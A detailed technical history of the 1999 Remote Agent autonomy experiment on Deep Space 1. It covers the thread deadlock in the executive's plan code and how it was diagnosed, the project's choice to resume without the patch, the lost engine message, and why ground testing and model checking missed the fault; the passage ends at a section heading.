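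By then, the team estimated that the experiment had met 70% of its objectives. JPL's announcements repeat this figure, but JPL probably got it from the team, so they are not independent confirmation. Nayak and colleagues list 13 specific objectives, of which five concerned the planner, five the executive and three Livingstone. Meeting nine of the 13 would give 69%, but they do not publish a count of objectives met, and they may not have weighted the objectives equally.

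The 70% estimate was based on which abilities the Remote Agent had demonstrated, so it could be high even though the plan had stalled after about 20 of the scheduled 48 hours. On the first day, the Remote Agent had planned on board, carried out the plan and replanned after a failure. It had yet to demonstrate, among other things, making a plan while an earlier one was running and responding to three more simulated failures. The objectives also included the low-level commands that the team had used on Tuesday to query the executive, though neither report makes clear whether the 70% included them.

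## Finding the fault in the executive's code

By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had traced the stall to a missing critical section in the code that carried out plans. According to Nayak and colleagues, this left two of the executive's threads in a race, and if the wrong one won, each would wait for an event from the other. Nayak's group does not print the code, but *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, includes part of it. They worked in a software-engineering group at NASA Ames that received the executive's source code later that week. Their extract is a loop of seven short lines from one of the threads, with the original names replaced for confidentiality.

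Here, A is the published thread and B is the other one. Their two events, named only "event1" and "event2" in the code, work like a request that B signals to A and a reply that A signals back.

### One pass through the loop

Each event has a counter, which goes up by one whenever a thread signals the event. Thread A also stores a copy of the request counter as it stood when A last dealt with a request. The loop then repeats these steps:

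1. Compare the request counter with the stored copy.
2. If the two numbers are equal, there has been no new request, so go to sleep until one comes. If they differ, skip the sleep.
3. Store the counter's current value and do the work, which the published version leaves out.
4. Signal the reply to B and go back to step 1.

A sleeping thread uses no processor time until a signal wakes it. If Thread A had stayed awake and kept comparing the two numbers, it would have wasted time on a slow processor that the Remote Agent shared with the flight software.

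The counter is there because a signal wakes only a thread that is already asleep. Suppose A has just signalled its reply, and B wakes up and sends the next request before A gets back to step 1. A finds that the counter has gone up and carries on without sleeping. Without the counter, A would go to sleep and miss that request.

So whoever wrote the loop knew that a thread could miss a signal and had guarded against it. The guard fails only between the comparison in step 1 and the start of the sleep in step 2. In the restaurant kitchen, the first cook has looked at the empty shelf but is still turning to watch her lamp.

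### The same request at three different moments

Havelund and colleagues do not print thread B's code, so its steps here are a reconstruction. They explain that B produces the events A waits for, and that A's signals trigger B. The simplest thread that fits this description signals a request and then sleeps until it receives a reply.

Suppose the request counter and A's stored copy are both 0, and B is about to send a request. A regular wake-up call from the flight software's timing service lets the Lisp scheduler interrupt one thread and run another. This time, the scheduler interrupts A just after A compares the two values.

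| Step | Thread running | What it does | Request counter | A's stored copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | Compares 0 with 0 and finds no new request | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | Signals a request, which raises the counter but wakes nobody, because A is not yet asleep | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B | Goes to sleep until a reply comes | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A | Continues where it left off and goes to sleep until a request comes | 1 | 0 |

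Both threads are now asleep. The counter is at 1 and the copy is at 0, so A would detect the missed request if it compared them again, but it cannot do so while asleep. Unless something else signals these events, both threads will stay asleep, because B cannot send another request until it gets a reply and A cannot reply until it gets a request.

If B sends its request slightly earlier, before A's comparison, the counter again rises to 1 and the signal again wakes nothing. But A now compares 1 with 0 and skips the sleep because they differ. It stores the 1, does its work and signals the reply, which wakes B.

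The request is also harmless if it comes slightly later, when A is already asleep. A compares 0 with 0 and goes to sleep. B then raises the counter to 1, and this time the signal wakes A, which stores the 1, does its work and replies. B does the same thing in all three cases, so whether the program continues depends only on when B's signal arrives.

If B's loop has the same form as A's, the deadlock could happen in a second way. B could check for a new reply and find none, and A could then signal one before B goes to sleep. B would miss the signal and go to sleep anyway. A would return to the top of its loop, find no new request and go to sleep too. The published code doesn't show whether B had this weakness.

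### Closing the gap

The repair is to put the comparison and the sleep inside one critical section. Once A begins its comparison, B must wait until A is asleep or has skipped the sleep. B's request can then arrive only before the comparison or after the sleep has begun, and the program handles both cases correctly. Havelund and colleagues had suggested the same change in 1997 for a similar error elsewhere in the executive.

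The protection must end at the moment A goes to sleep. If A kept the other threads out while it slept, B could never send the request that would wake it, and the repair would itself cause a deadlock. Going to sleep must therefore put A on the list of threads waiting for a request and let the other threads run again, in a single step.

Protecting each operation separately would not prevent the deadlock. Havelund and colleagues wrote a Java version of the loop in which waiting for an event and signalling it are both protected operations, so two threads cannot interfere with each other in the middle of one, but it still deadlocks. With the numbers from the table, A reads the counter, gets 0 and finishes its comparison. B then raises the counter to 1 and looks for a sleeping thread. Finally, A goes to sleep based on the 0 it read, which is now out of date, even though every operation finished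 without interference.

The cooks would still have this problem if they only agreed not to interrupt each other mid-movement. The second cook could put down her tray and flash the lamp after the first had looked at the shelf but before the first had turned to the lamp.

Another repair would be to pass A's stored copy to the operation that puts the thread to sleep. That operation would then make the comparison itself, under the same protection that covers signalling. This also closes the gap, and it prevents programmers who use the operation from leaving the gap open by accident.

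The team wrote a patch soon after finding the fault. Its text does not appear in their reports, but they describe the fault as a missing critical section, so the patch presumably added one around these lines. JPL described the bug as easy to fix permanently in the following months.

### From two sleeping threads to a few lines of code

The reports give little detail on how the team traced the blocked plan to this loop, and neither names the person who found the fault. The team did not stop the experiment until 4:10 pm, so the last part of the search was probably short, unless they had a suspicion before then.

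The most useful clue was probably the overdue event that Garret recalls in the CoRecursive interview. A programmer who knows which event a thread is waiting for can search the source code for its name and find the code that signals it and the code that waits for it. In the faulty loop, the wait comes directly after the comparison that should have made it unnecessary. An experienced programmer who already suspected a missed signal would probably have looked there first.

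However, two sleeping threads do not prove that a signal went missing, because the executive would have looked much the same if B had gone to sleep without sending its request. That would have been a different fault in different code. Comparing the counter with A's stored copy could have shown which fault had occurred. The counter would be higher if B had sent the request and A had missed it, and the two numbers would be equal if B had never sent it. The team could have asked for both numbers before the stop if the executive's low-level commands let them read variables, but the reports do not mention them doing so.

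They could also have tested their explanation on the ground. Inserting a short pause between the comparison and the sleep would make the gap much longer, so the deadlock would occur often instead of almost never. No such test appears in the reports either.

Still, there is good reason to accept the team's diagnosis. It explains why both threads were waiting, why the failure was so rare, and why the rest of the program kept running. Havelund and colleagues found the same fault in the source code without being told where it was, and they call the fault "suspected and eventually confirmed".

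### Which threads they were

Nayak et al. and Bernard et al. both state that the two threads belonged to the executive. However, messages that Havelund et al. received that week, before they began their own search, suggested that the failure involved "handshaking" between a planner process and an executive process. In a handshake, each side signals and then waits for the other to respond, which fits the loop. JPL's announcement mentions only a timing error while two parts of the program were exchanging information, which is consistent with either account.

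The experiment team's statement deserves more weight because the team made the diagnosis and wrote its reports afterwards. Havelund and colleagues describe the handshake only as something they had been told about before they saw the fault, and in their own summary of the flight they refer simply to two concurrent threads.

Both versions may be partly right. Bernard and colleagues list an executive activity that requests the next plan from the planner and receives it. A thread responsible for that activity would belong to the executive, but someone describing the problem in a hurry might well place it on the planner's side. When the first run ended, the Remote Agent had not yet shown that it could make a new plan while carrying out an old one. The executive may therefore have stalled just before requesting the new plan, but it could also have stalled at any earlier point.

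It is also unclear why the deadlock stopped the whole plan. Havelund and colleagues describe the executive as having three layers: core services for running concurrent tasks, engine modules that include a plan runner, and programs for a particular mission's tasks. The team's phrase "plan execution code" seems to refer to the plan runner. If A was the thread that started and ended the plan's steps, its sleep would explain why no timeline moved forward and why the engine never received its shutdown command. The published loop cannot confirm this because the extract omits the work that A did.

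### How the fault got into the code

According to Havelund and colleagues, the faulty code was written after their 1997 study ended, so it was at most about two years old when it flew. Only Garret explains how it came to be written.

The executive's programmers worked in ESL, a language Garret had designed on top of Lisp. In the CoRecursive interview, he says its structure was meant to make race conditions and deadlocks impossible as long as programmers used only its constructs. A programmer he had hired to write the spacecraft's code could not work out how to get a particular behaviour from those constructs and instead called a lower-level Lisp construct, which bypassed ESL's protections.

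Garret does not blame the programmer. He says he never made it clear that the lower-level constructs were off limits, because he assumed the programmer would work that out. He describes himself as a very bad manager at the time and says he gave the programmer little more than an instruction to do the job.

He gave this account from memory 23 years later, and it clears the language he designed, though not his management. The published code gives it some support. The loop reads the event counter as "esl::event-count". In Common Lisp, the dialect used for the Remote Agent, a single colon is enough to access a package's public names, but internal names need a double colon. The double colon therefore suggests that the programmer was reading a counter internal to ESL and managing the test by hand. This is not proof, because a double colon also works with public names, and Havelund and colleagues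 changed some of the names before they printed the code.

Garret's mention of a lower-level Lisp construct fits less well, because the loop appears to wait and signal with ESL's own event operations. The call he remembers may have been in the omitted code, or he may have been loosely describing the direct use of the counter.

A single programmer's shortcut cannot be the whole explanation, because people who worked on the executive's core services, the layer the other code relied on, had made the same mistake. The 1997 error in that layer had the same gap between test and sleep. An ESL construct that combined the two would have protected everyone who used it, but Garret does not say whether ESL had one that met the programmer's needs.

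Garret also says that the team had a formal proof of the language's safety guarantees, and that the bypass made the proof's central assumption false. Havelund and colleagues describe a more limited analysis. They checked a simplified model of some of the core services, found errors in it, and did not check the rest of the executive. Garret may have meant a different analysis, but this one could not have guaranteed that the flight code was free of deadlocks, even if every programmer had kept to ESL.

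### Why Livingstone could not help

People had to diagnose the deadlock because Livingstone, the Remote Agent's component for diagnosing faults, modelled only hardware. It described each hardware component as a small set of modes, such as open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed for a valve, and searched for a failure only when the sensor readings did not match its predictions.

On Tuesday morning, Livingstone found no mismatch between the readings and the engine's predicted state. It based its predictions on the commands the executive had sent, not on the plan. The executive had commanded the engine to thrust and had never sent the shutdown command, so the readings from the thrusting engine matched the prediction.

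Bernard and colleagues point out that Livingstone's models also included an "unknown" failure mode, which let it detect component failures nobody had foreseen. This would not have helped either, because the mode applied when a component's behaviour matched none of its known modes, and the engine was behaving as it should after a command to thrust.

Adding the executive's threads to Livingstone's model would not have been a simple fix. Livingstone would have needed readings that showed what each thread was waiting for, and a rule for telling a deadlock from the executive's normal long waits. It would also have needed another way to act on its findings, since it normally passed its repairs to the executive.

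Some of the Remote Agent's other safeguards had the same weakness of depending on the executive. The executive could watch for missed deadlines and abandon the plan if it found one. The plan could also contain an activity that set a timer and stopped the engine when the time ran out. Both were meant to catch an action that took too long, but neither had stopped the engine by the time the team noticed it was still running.

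## Choosing how to resume

The Remote Agent had issued a back-up command when it started the ion engine, and this command eventually turned the engine off, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999). Rayman was deputy mission manager of Deep Space 1 and kept the log for the public. The stall had done no lasting harm, so the project could decide how to use the rest of the week without having to handle an emergency.

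### Four ways to spend the rest of the week

The project could have ended the experiment there. The team estimated that it had already met 70% of its objectives, and Deep Space 1's operators needed time to prepare for the asteroid encounter on 29 July. But stopping would have left some of the harder abilities undemonstrated and ended the Remote Agent's only flight in a deadlock.

Uploading the patch and restarting would have removed a fault that the team understood, probably with a small code change. But it would have been hard to show that the patch worked. The unpatched program had gone through thousands of ground runs without a deadlock, so a clean run of the patched program would have been almost no evidence that the fault was gone. A few runs also could not have ruled out a new fault, such as a critical section that kept other threads out for too long.

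Controllers could also have restarted the two-day scenario without changing the program, though neither of the team's reports mentions anyone proposing this. The team had rehearsed that scenario in full, but most of a second run would have repeated what the first had shown, including about 12 hours of thrust that the spacecraft no longer needed to stay on course. The deadlock could also have recurred during the 48 hours.

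The team instead proposed a new six-hour scenario with some ion-engine thrust, three simulated failures and back-to-back planning, in which the planner prepares the next plan while the executive carries out the current one. Bernard and colleagues write that the team designed, built and tested this scenario, together with the patch, within about 10 hours overnight. They tested it on Papabed, which ran no faster than real time, so the team could have made at most one complete run with the patch that night.

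### What the project accepted and refused

The team presented its proposal at the project's meeting on Wednesday 19 May. The project accepted the new scenario but refused the patch, on the grounds that the team had not tested it enough. According to Nayak and colleagues, the project also relied on a judgement that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours.

The approval seems to have been conditional. At 8:30 that evening, Rayman still described a Friday run as possible only if further analysis showed that the risk was acceptable. In his entry for 23 May, he reports that it did. JPL's web page on the technology also mentions an analysis that found it safe to continue without a fix, but the page does not include the analysis.

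The team accepted the new scenario but not the patch, although both were produced in one night. The scenario carried less risk because it consisted of goals and simulated failures and did not change the program's code. If the team had designed it badly, the planner might have failed to find a plan, and the spacecraft would have waited in standby. A mistake in the patch could have affected anything the executive did. Much of the scenario was also familiar to the team, which had long before prepared for a sensor failure in the cancelled 12-hour scenario and a thruster valve stuck closed in the six-day scenario.

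Nayak said in JPL's announcement that the ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan without the on-board planner. That is believable for a conventional sequence, but the fast work also depended on people who could write goals for the Remote Agent. Bernard and colleagues call this a "black art" that only one or two team members could practise, and the team had no efficient tools for creating new scenarios. If those people had been unavailable that night, there might have been no proposal on Wednesday.

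Because of the project's decision, the new scenario would run on the unpatched program on Friday, but the team had tested it on Tuesday night with the patched one. The reports mention no separate test of the new combination, although there was time for one on Wednesday and Thursday. According to the reports, the team did write and test a contingency procedure that would have let it meet most of the objectives even if the deadlock had come back, but they don't give the steps.

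### How likely was a second deadlock?

The team based its judgement on experience with the ground testbeds and did not publish a number. The following arithmetic is an illustration, and nobody on the project is known to have used it.

Suppose that the deadlock occurs at a constant rate of *r* per hour, regardless of what the program is doing or how long it has been running. The chance of at least one deadlock in *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*rt*). Havelund and colleagues report that the deadlock did not appear in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground. In flight, it appeared once in about 20 hours.

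| Record used | Deadlocks | Hours | Rate per hour | Chance in 6 hours | Chance in 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground and flight together | 1 | 320 | 0.003 | about 2% | about 14% |
| Flight alone | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | about 26% | about 91% |

"Very low" fairly describes 2% but not 26%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether the threads took turns in flight much as they had on the ground. A difference in timing, such as in how quickly the flight software responded, could have made the deadlock more or less common.

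If the deadlock rate was the same on the ground and in flight, the chance that the single deadlock would fall in the 20 flight hours, out of 320 in total, was about 6%. If the rate on the ground had been one in 20 hours, the chance of getting through 300 hours there without a deadlock would have been less than one in a million. So either the team was unlucky on 18 May or the spacecraft behaved differently from the testbeds. Havelund and colleagues write that the testing had not anticipated the conditions under which the deadlock occurred in flight. That favours a real difference, in which case the 300 clean hours were poor evidence of what would happen on Friday.

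The 26% estimate is also uncertain, because it is based on a single failure. Given one deadlock after 20 hours, a conventional 95% interval for the chance of a deadlock during a six-hour flight runs from under 1% to about 67%.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. The executive was at risk only when a thread passed through the unprotected gap in its loop. A long period of thrust may include few such passes per hour, while failures and replanning probably produce many. Friday's scenario packed three failures and back-to-back planning into six hours, so it may have been riskier than six average hours. If the deadlock arose in an exchange between the planner and the executive, as one early message suggested, back-to-back planning would have repeated that kind of exchange.

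Counting runs gives a more reassuring estimate than counting hours, but a less reliable one for the spacecraft, because most of the runs used simplified testbeds and their lengths varied. Muscettola said in JPL's announcement that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. One deadlock in 3,000 runs is a risk of about 0.03% per run.

The team could decide to fly without knowing the exact probability of another deadlock. The first deadlock had not endangered the spacecraft, controllers could still shut off the experiment with one command, and the team now had a procedure for handling a second deadlock. Even if the probability was 26%, the run would probably avoid the deadlock, while ending the experiment would certainly have left the remaining objectives unmet.

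The decision to refuse the patch depends more on the estimate. If the patch removed the fault, it was worth sending only if it was less likely to cause trouble than the deadlock was to return. With a 2% risk of recurrence, the project would have had to be 98% sure of code that the team had tested for one night. With a 26% risk, 74% would have been enough, and many engineers would have that much confidence in a small fix to a fault they understood. The project's choice therefore looks best if the ground record was a good guide to flight, which the deadlock had made less certain. Still, the project had a reason to refuse the patch at either figure, because controllers knew how to recognize and respond to the old fault, whereas a fault in the patch would have been new to everybody.

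### The lost message of 21 May

According to NASA's home page for the Remote Agent, the second run began at 7:15 a.m. Pacific time on Friday 21 May. It ended with a stop command at 1:30 p.m., and the deadlock did not return. Under both estimates, a run without the deadlock was the more likely outcome, so this result does little to show which estimate was better.

Rayman describes how the Remote Agent handled the three simulated failures. When an electronics unit appeared to have failed, it restored the unit by reactivating it. When a sensor gave false readings, it attributed the fault to the sensor and not the device being measured. When one of the small thrusters used for turning the spacecraft appeared to be stuck closed, it switched to a control mode that did not need that thruster.

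The unplanned problem occurred as the executive began starting the ion engine. The executive sent the preparatory commands one at a time and used messages from the flight software, called monitor values, to check whether each had taken effect. The engine carried out one command correctly, but the message confirming it never reached the Remote Agent. Bernard and colleagues place the loss somewhere between the flight software and the RAX manager, which relayed such messages.

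From that moment, the Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state was wrong, because the engine had moved on to its next state and the Remote Agent had no evidence of it. Without the confirmation, the executive gave up on starting the engine and went on with the rest of the plan. This was reasonable given the information it had, and Nayak and colleagues call it correct. On Tuesday, by contrast, two threads had waited for events with no way to stop waiting.

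If the flight software had repeated its monitor values at regular intervals, a later message could have corrected the estimate after one was lost. The team knew before the flight that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages, but had considered such repeats to be outside the scope of the experiment.

Bernard and colleagues describe the mismatch as fortunately benign. The engine was not thrusting, and nothing the team still needed to demonstrate depended on it. A message lost at another point might have mattered more. For example, if the engine had begun to thrust while the Remote Agent still estimated that it was off, the executive might have turned the spacecraft for another activity without first shutting the engine down.

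The team quickly used telemetry to trace the problem to one message that either had not been sent or had not been received, but nobody established why it went missing. Nayak and colleagues record that the investigation was still open on 28 May, and Bernard's group gave no cause in their final report the following year. Two days after the run, Rayman wrote that the investigation had shown that the problem would not affect later use of the engine. This finding mattered most to the project because Deep Space 1 still had to reach its asteroid.

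### What "100% of objectives" covered

Friday's run did not complete its scenario, because the engine never thrust. The team nevertheless claimed that the two runs together had met 100% of the experiment's objectives, and JPL repeated the claim.

As with Tuesday's 70%, the team counted the abilities demonstrated in either run, not the scenarios completed. Rayman explains that Friday's thrust was unnecessary for this count because the Remote Agent had already started the engine earlier in the week. No objective required a complete run without a software fault, so the deadlock and the lost message didn't lower the score.

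The 100% therefore shows that each ability worked at least once, but not how often it would work. The team also did the scoring itself and published no list matching each objective to an event in flight. One objective was for the executive to carry out plans made on the ground as well as on board. The 12-hour scenario built around a ground-made plan was cancelled, and neither report mentions such a plan in its description of the two flight runs. The team may have met this objective in a way it did not describe, but the total is difficult to check from the published evidence.

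### Did the experiment help or harm autonomy at NASA?

Nayak and colleagues thought the bug had helped their case. They were not surprised that the project refused the patch, but they called it remarkable that the project readily accepted a new scenario, and took this as evidence of "a high level of confidence" in the Remote Agent. They saw the quick redesign as an unexpected validation of the program, and thought NASA missions had become more willing to use highly autonomous systems.

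The first part of this claim is easier to support than the second. The project did let the team fly a scenario that had not existed three days earlier. But it could turn Remote Agent off with a single command and had little to lose, so its consent shows that it trusted the whole arrangement, including the safeguards. Nayak's group was writing within weeks of the flight, so it could only report what it hoped would happen on other missions.

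According to JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated on Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award*, the Remote Agent later shared NASA's Software of the Year award with Genoa, a program for predicting the ageing and failure of materials. There were 50 entries. Several groups at NASA also began to build on the Remote Agent. Bernard and colleagues list plans for the X-34 and X-37 experimental reusable space vehicles, for making propellant on Mars, and for Deep Space Three, a mission with two or three cooperating spacecraft.

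Garret took a much darker view, calling the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" in the abstract of his 2012 talk and giving it as the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since. He does not explain there how the flight had that effect. In the CoRecursive interview, he attributes much of the project's failure to events before the flight. Four teams from three institutions had to combine their work with nobody really in charge of the whole, and his bluntness had antagonised experienced spacecraft engineers. The project had reduced the Remote Agent from running the mission to a short experiment before the flight, so the deadlock did not cause that reduction.

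NASA's later flights contradict the broad form of Garret's claim. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) surveys the autonomous software that flew after the Remote Agent. The most important counterexample is the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One, a satellite from the same New Millennium series as Deep Space 1. The software included an on-board planner and an executive, and could analyse the satellite's images and change its plan to take more pictures of something interesting. NASA intended it as a six-month demonstration, but it became the mission's main operations software and served from 2004 to 2017. It had been in use for about eight years when Garret gave his talk.

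His narrower claim, that no other interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control, is better supported. Earth Observing One orbited the Earth, so it was not interplanetary. Chien describes software called AEGIS that lets Mars rovers choose targets for their instruments using criteria set by scientists, which is real autonomy but far less than control of a whole spacecraft. The closest successor in his survey is a scheduler meant to control most of the Perseverance rover's activities, including when it sleeps and wakes. When Chien wrote in spring 2022, the scheduler was planned to enter use in 2023, 24 years after the Remote Agent flew.

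The Remote Agent itself fared worse than the idea behind it. None of the flights that Bernard's group had planned appears in Chien's survey. A later version of Livingstone flew on Earth Observing One as an experiment, but the mission did not use it for operations. The Remote Agent's developers were also moving away from Lisp. They were already rewriting the planner and Livingstone in C++ by 2000, and the Autonomous Sciencecraft was written mainly in C++ and C, which must have looked like defeat to Garret.

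Chien worked at JPL and had contributed to the Remote Agent, so he was not a neutral observer, but the dates and uses of the later software do not depend on his opinion. They show that the experiment did not stop NASA from flying autonomous software. Chien does not trace the decision to use the Autonomous Sciencecraft to what happened on Deep Space 1, so they are not evidence that the experiment persuaded anyone to fly more.

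## Why ground testing had not shown the fault

Four engineers, each working half-time for six months, designed, ran and analysed the Remote Agent's formal tests, with no established method to follow. In *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, written before the flight, Smith, Millar and colleagues list a credible test strategy that would also suit larger missions as one of the experiment's objectives. The Remote Agent was meant to cope with almost anything that happened to a spacecraft, so it could behave in far more ways than anyone could test. The engineers therefore had to choose which situations to try, and on which computers.

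### Many runs on simulators, few on flight hardware

The cheapest testbeds were UNIX workstations running a simulator that the team had written. Two machines called Babybeds ran the same kind of simulator on a commercial processor, and the Radbed ran it on the type of processor used in flight. Papabed added the real flight software and the project's official simulators. The Hotbench and the DS1 testbed also had spare flight hardware. Bernard and colleagues give these figures:

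| Testbed | Processor speed relative to the spacecraft | Ready | Formal tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNIX | 35 times | August 1997 | 269 of the planner, for each of 6 releases |
| Babybed | 7 times | February 1998 | more than 300, for each of 6 releases |
| Radbed | the same | April 1998 | no separate count |
| Papabed | the same | November 1998 | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | the same | March 1999 | 10, for each of 2 releases |
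| DS1 testbed | the same | April 1999 | 2, on the final release |

The team's simulator imitated only the flight software's messages and the delays before they arrived, so it could skip idle time and run the six-day scenario in less than an hour. The real flight software could not skip ahead. The testbeds with flight hardware were also in high demand and hard to set up, and the team managed only ten tests in four weeks on the Hotbench. The team lost more time because it lacked tools for writing scenarios. To test a thruster failure during a turn, for example, the engineers had to run a standard scenario for about six hours until it reached its first turn.

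Multiplying the tests by the releases gives about 3,400 runs, close to the 3,000 that Muscettola mentioned. Nearly half of these tested the planner alone, so they could not have exposed a fault in the code that carried out plans. Only about 30 included the real flight software. These counts exclude the developers' heavy use of Papabed while fitting the Remote Agent to the flight software.

Nayak and colleagues call this a pyramid approach, with many tests on the simple testbeds at the bottom and few on the realistic ones at the top. They justified it by noting that the Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with its surroundings on every testbed. If the executive responded wrongly to a stuck switch, it would probably do so on both a Babybed and the spacecraft. That argument doesn't apply to thread timing, which depends on the processor and whatever else is running.

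The team used its few runs on flight hardware mainly for the standard scenarios and for checking that the Remote Agent could not harm the spacecraft. As Havelund and colleagues point out, the Remote Agent was an experiment and did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. This was a reasonable use of scarce time because the Remote Agent had an off switch, but it gave priority to dangerous faults over faults that would only stop the experiment.

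More computers alone would not have allowed many more tests. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) breaks down a typical round of planner testing, which took 5.6 work-weeks. Running the tests and the automatic checks took only 0.1 work-weeks. The engineers spent 3 work-weeks updating and debugging the test cases and tools, largely because the planner's inputs kept changing, and much of the remaining time working out why tests had failed.

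### What the tests varied

The team used a method it called baseline testing. Engineers started with the scenario they expected to fly and changed the goals, the timing and severity of simulated failures, and the flight software's responses. For the planner, they varied 20 quantities, including the number of asteroids to photograph, the thrust level and the length of turns. Livingstone's 110 tests covered the most likely hardware failures.

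The executive had no test set of its own comparable to the planner's or Livingstone's. The engineers tested it with those two sets and with 20 scenarios in which all three components worked together. Its threads therefore ran in many tests, but the published descriptions mention no tests aimed at the order in which the threads ran.

In one late set of planner tests, the engineers knew which input mattered and could choose its values. The two-day scenario had 172,800 possible times for making a new plan, one for each second. The engineers worked out 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, then tested 88 start times at, near or between them and found two new bugs. They could not choose thread orders in the same way, because the scheduler determined the order afresh in every run.

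Passing a test was therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it would have been for a single-threaded program. Pecheur uses the Remote Agent in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* to illustrate that a program can pass a scenario once and may fail it the next time, because the same inputs can lead to a different sequence of steps. Repeating the tests for six releases gave the deadlock more opportunities to occur, but did not guarantee that the threads would ever run in the order that caused it.

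The thousands of clean passes that Nayak and colleagues report from the ground could have missed a rare fault. Suppose, for illustration, that each pass through the loop has an independent 1-in-5,000 chance of producing the fatal order. The chance of 3,000 passes without a deadlock is then (1 − 1/5,000)^3,000, or about 55%. The team would have needed about 15,000 passes for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

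If the order of events that caused the deadlock was rarer on the ground than in flight, one reason may be that scheduling is highly sensitive to the operating system and other running tasks, as Havelund and colleagues explain. The Lisp system originally used a frequent wake-up call to switch between threads. This conflicted with the design of the flight software, so the developers changed the scheduler to use a less frequent call from the flight software's timing service. When one thread could interrupt another therefore depended partly on software that almost none of the formal runs included.

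Skipping idle time may also have mattered. In the published loop, the sleep is inside an operation named "warp-safe", and "warp" was the team's word for skipping time, so someone had probably adapted this wait for the fast simulators. Havelund and colleagues do not explain the name, and there is no evidence that the adaptation contributed to the fault.

Checking the test results more thoroughly would not have revealed the fault. Pecheur describes how a group at JPL loaded the messages from about 60 test runs into a database and checked them against the spacecraft's operating rules and the expected flow of messages. All the runs passed. The check could detect only mistakes that occurred in a recorded run, and the deadlock had not yet happened.

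### The change board

The team became less free to correct the faults it did find. From January 1999, a change control board of senior members of the experiment reviewed every new bug. They examined the proposed fix down to the individual lines of code and voted on whether to allow it. Closer to the flight, the Deep Space 1 project set up its own board to review the changes.

The team's board rejected 18 of 66 requests: 10 of the first 46, 2 of the next 10, and 6 of the last 10. The rejection rate appears to have risen suddenly near the end, although Nayak and colleagues, who report these figures, describe a steady rise.

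The board reasoned that any fix would alter a program that had already passed several rounds of testing. Checking that the fix had not broken something else meant repeating those tests, and there was no longer time to do that on the slower testbeds. The board therefore often preferred to keep the tested program and choose a scenario that avoided the bug, rather than fly a modified program with little evidence that it worked. The project reasoned in much the same way when it refused the patch on 19 May.

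This approach depends on knowing which situations trigger a bug, so it could not protect the flight from a fault that nobody had found. Even if somebody had discovered the missing critical section in April, the board could not have avoided it by leaving a certain goal or hardware failure out of the scenario. The board would have had to accept the risk of a deadlock or allow a late change to the code that carried out every plan.

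### How many bugs the testing found

The sources give three very different totals. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports from April 1997 to April 1999, of which 233 concerned the planner, 100 the executive and 85 Livingstone. Most of the others concerned the simulator, communication, the RAX manager or the system as a whole. Not every report described a bug, because developers and testers could also file one to request a change or as a reminder.

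Nayak and colleagues write that the team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months on the Babybeds and the Radbed, which is more than the total number of problem reports filed over two years. Their count may include bugs that developers fixed during software integration and often never formally reported. They may also have counted failed tests, and Smith and colleagues point out that 50 failed tests may come from 50 bugs or from one.

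Havelund and colleagues report only 100 to 200 bugs found in 18 months on the simpler testbeds. They may have counted only distinct faults, or only those found in formal tests. Even so, the figure looks low for the whole Remote Agent, because Smith and colleagues list 193 bugs in the planner alone.

The dates of the problem reports are a better warning of remaining faults than these totals. The Remote Agent team was still finding problems at a high rate when it ran out of time. People filed 91 new reports between January and April 1999, partly because the Remote Agent had begun running with the real flight software only a few months before. After the project cut the Remote Agent back to an experiment in 1997, it had required the team to keep contact with the flight team to a minimum. The Remote Agent first ran on Papabed in November 1998, and it took another month before it could make and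 carry out a plan there.

### Testing the models and testing the engines

Bernard and colleagues also sorted the problem reports by whether they concerned a model or an engine. A model describes one spacecraft, and an engine is the general-purpose code that uses the model, such as the planner's search or the executive's code for running tasks. Engineers would write new models for a new mission but could keep the engines.

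Because time was limited, the team focused its formal tests on the models. Every test had to run an engine, so the engines also received some testing indirectly. Bernard and colleagues call this a reasonable strategy, because code that has worked unchanged for years with many different models is probably sound. They admit that this reasoning doesn't apply to newer code, and the faulty loop was fairly new.

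The problem reports gave little reason to worry about the engines. Fewer than 10% of the planner's reports concerned its engine, and the last dated from September 1998. Most of the executive's reports were about making it work with the planner and Livingstone, and its programming language, ESL, caused hardly any. But a low number of reports can also mean that few tests were likely to reveal engine faults.

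Smith and colleagues provide some evidence for this second explanation. Tests that systematically varied the planner's inputs found 88% of the known bugs that made it produce a wrong plan or run out of time, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces. The rest were found by special interface tests or by chance during development. Smith and colleagues must have defined an engine bug more broadly than Bernard's group did, since they counted 57 of the planner's 193 bugs as engine bugs. Varying the inputs was probably even less effective for the executive, where a fault could also depend on the order in which its threads ran.

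Pecheur thinks engineers writing models for a new mission should be able to trust the engine as a C programmer trusts the compiler. He also proposes testing the real program under a test driver that controls which part runs next. This would have let the engineers try different thread orders deliberately. In 2000 he knew of little work on testing complete systems this way.

Bernard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the engines. They consider it "a much better approach" to validate the logic of a concurrent engine like the executive with formal methods, which use mathematical analysis and can cover thread orders that tests miss. They concede that this is expensive but argue that several missions could share the cost because the engines stay the same. This argument was weaker for the Remote Agent's existing code, since the team was already replacing its Lisp components and expected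 to rewrite the executive in C by the end of 2000. For later engines, Bernard and colleagues recommend formal validation and thorough testing before anyone builds a mission's models on them.

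## The 1997 model-checking study

In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Klaus Havelund, Mike Lowry and John Penix at NASA Ames analysed some of the executive's core services with the model checker SPIN. A model checker searches every state that a finite model of a program can reach and looks for violations of a stated property. The researchers found five errors, one of which had the same form as the fault that later stopped the Remote Agent in space.

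### How SPIN works

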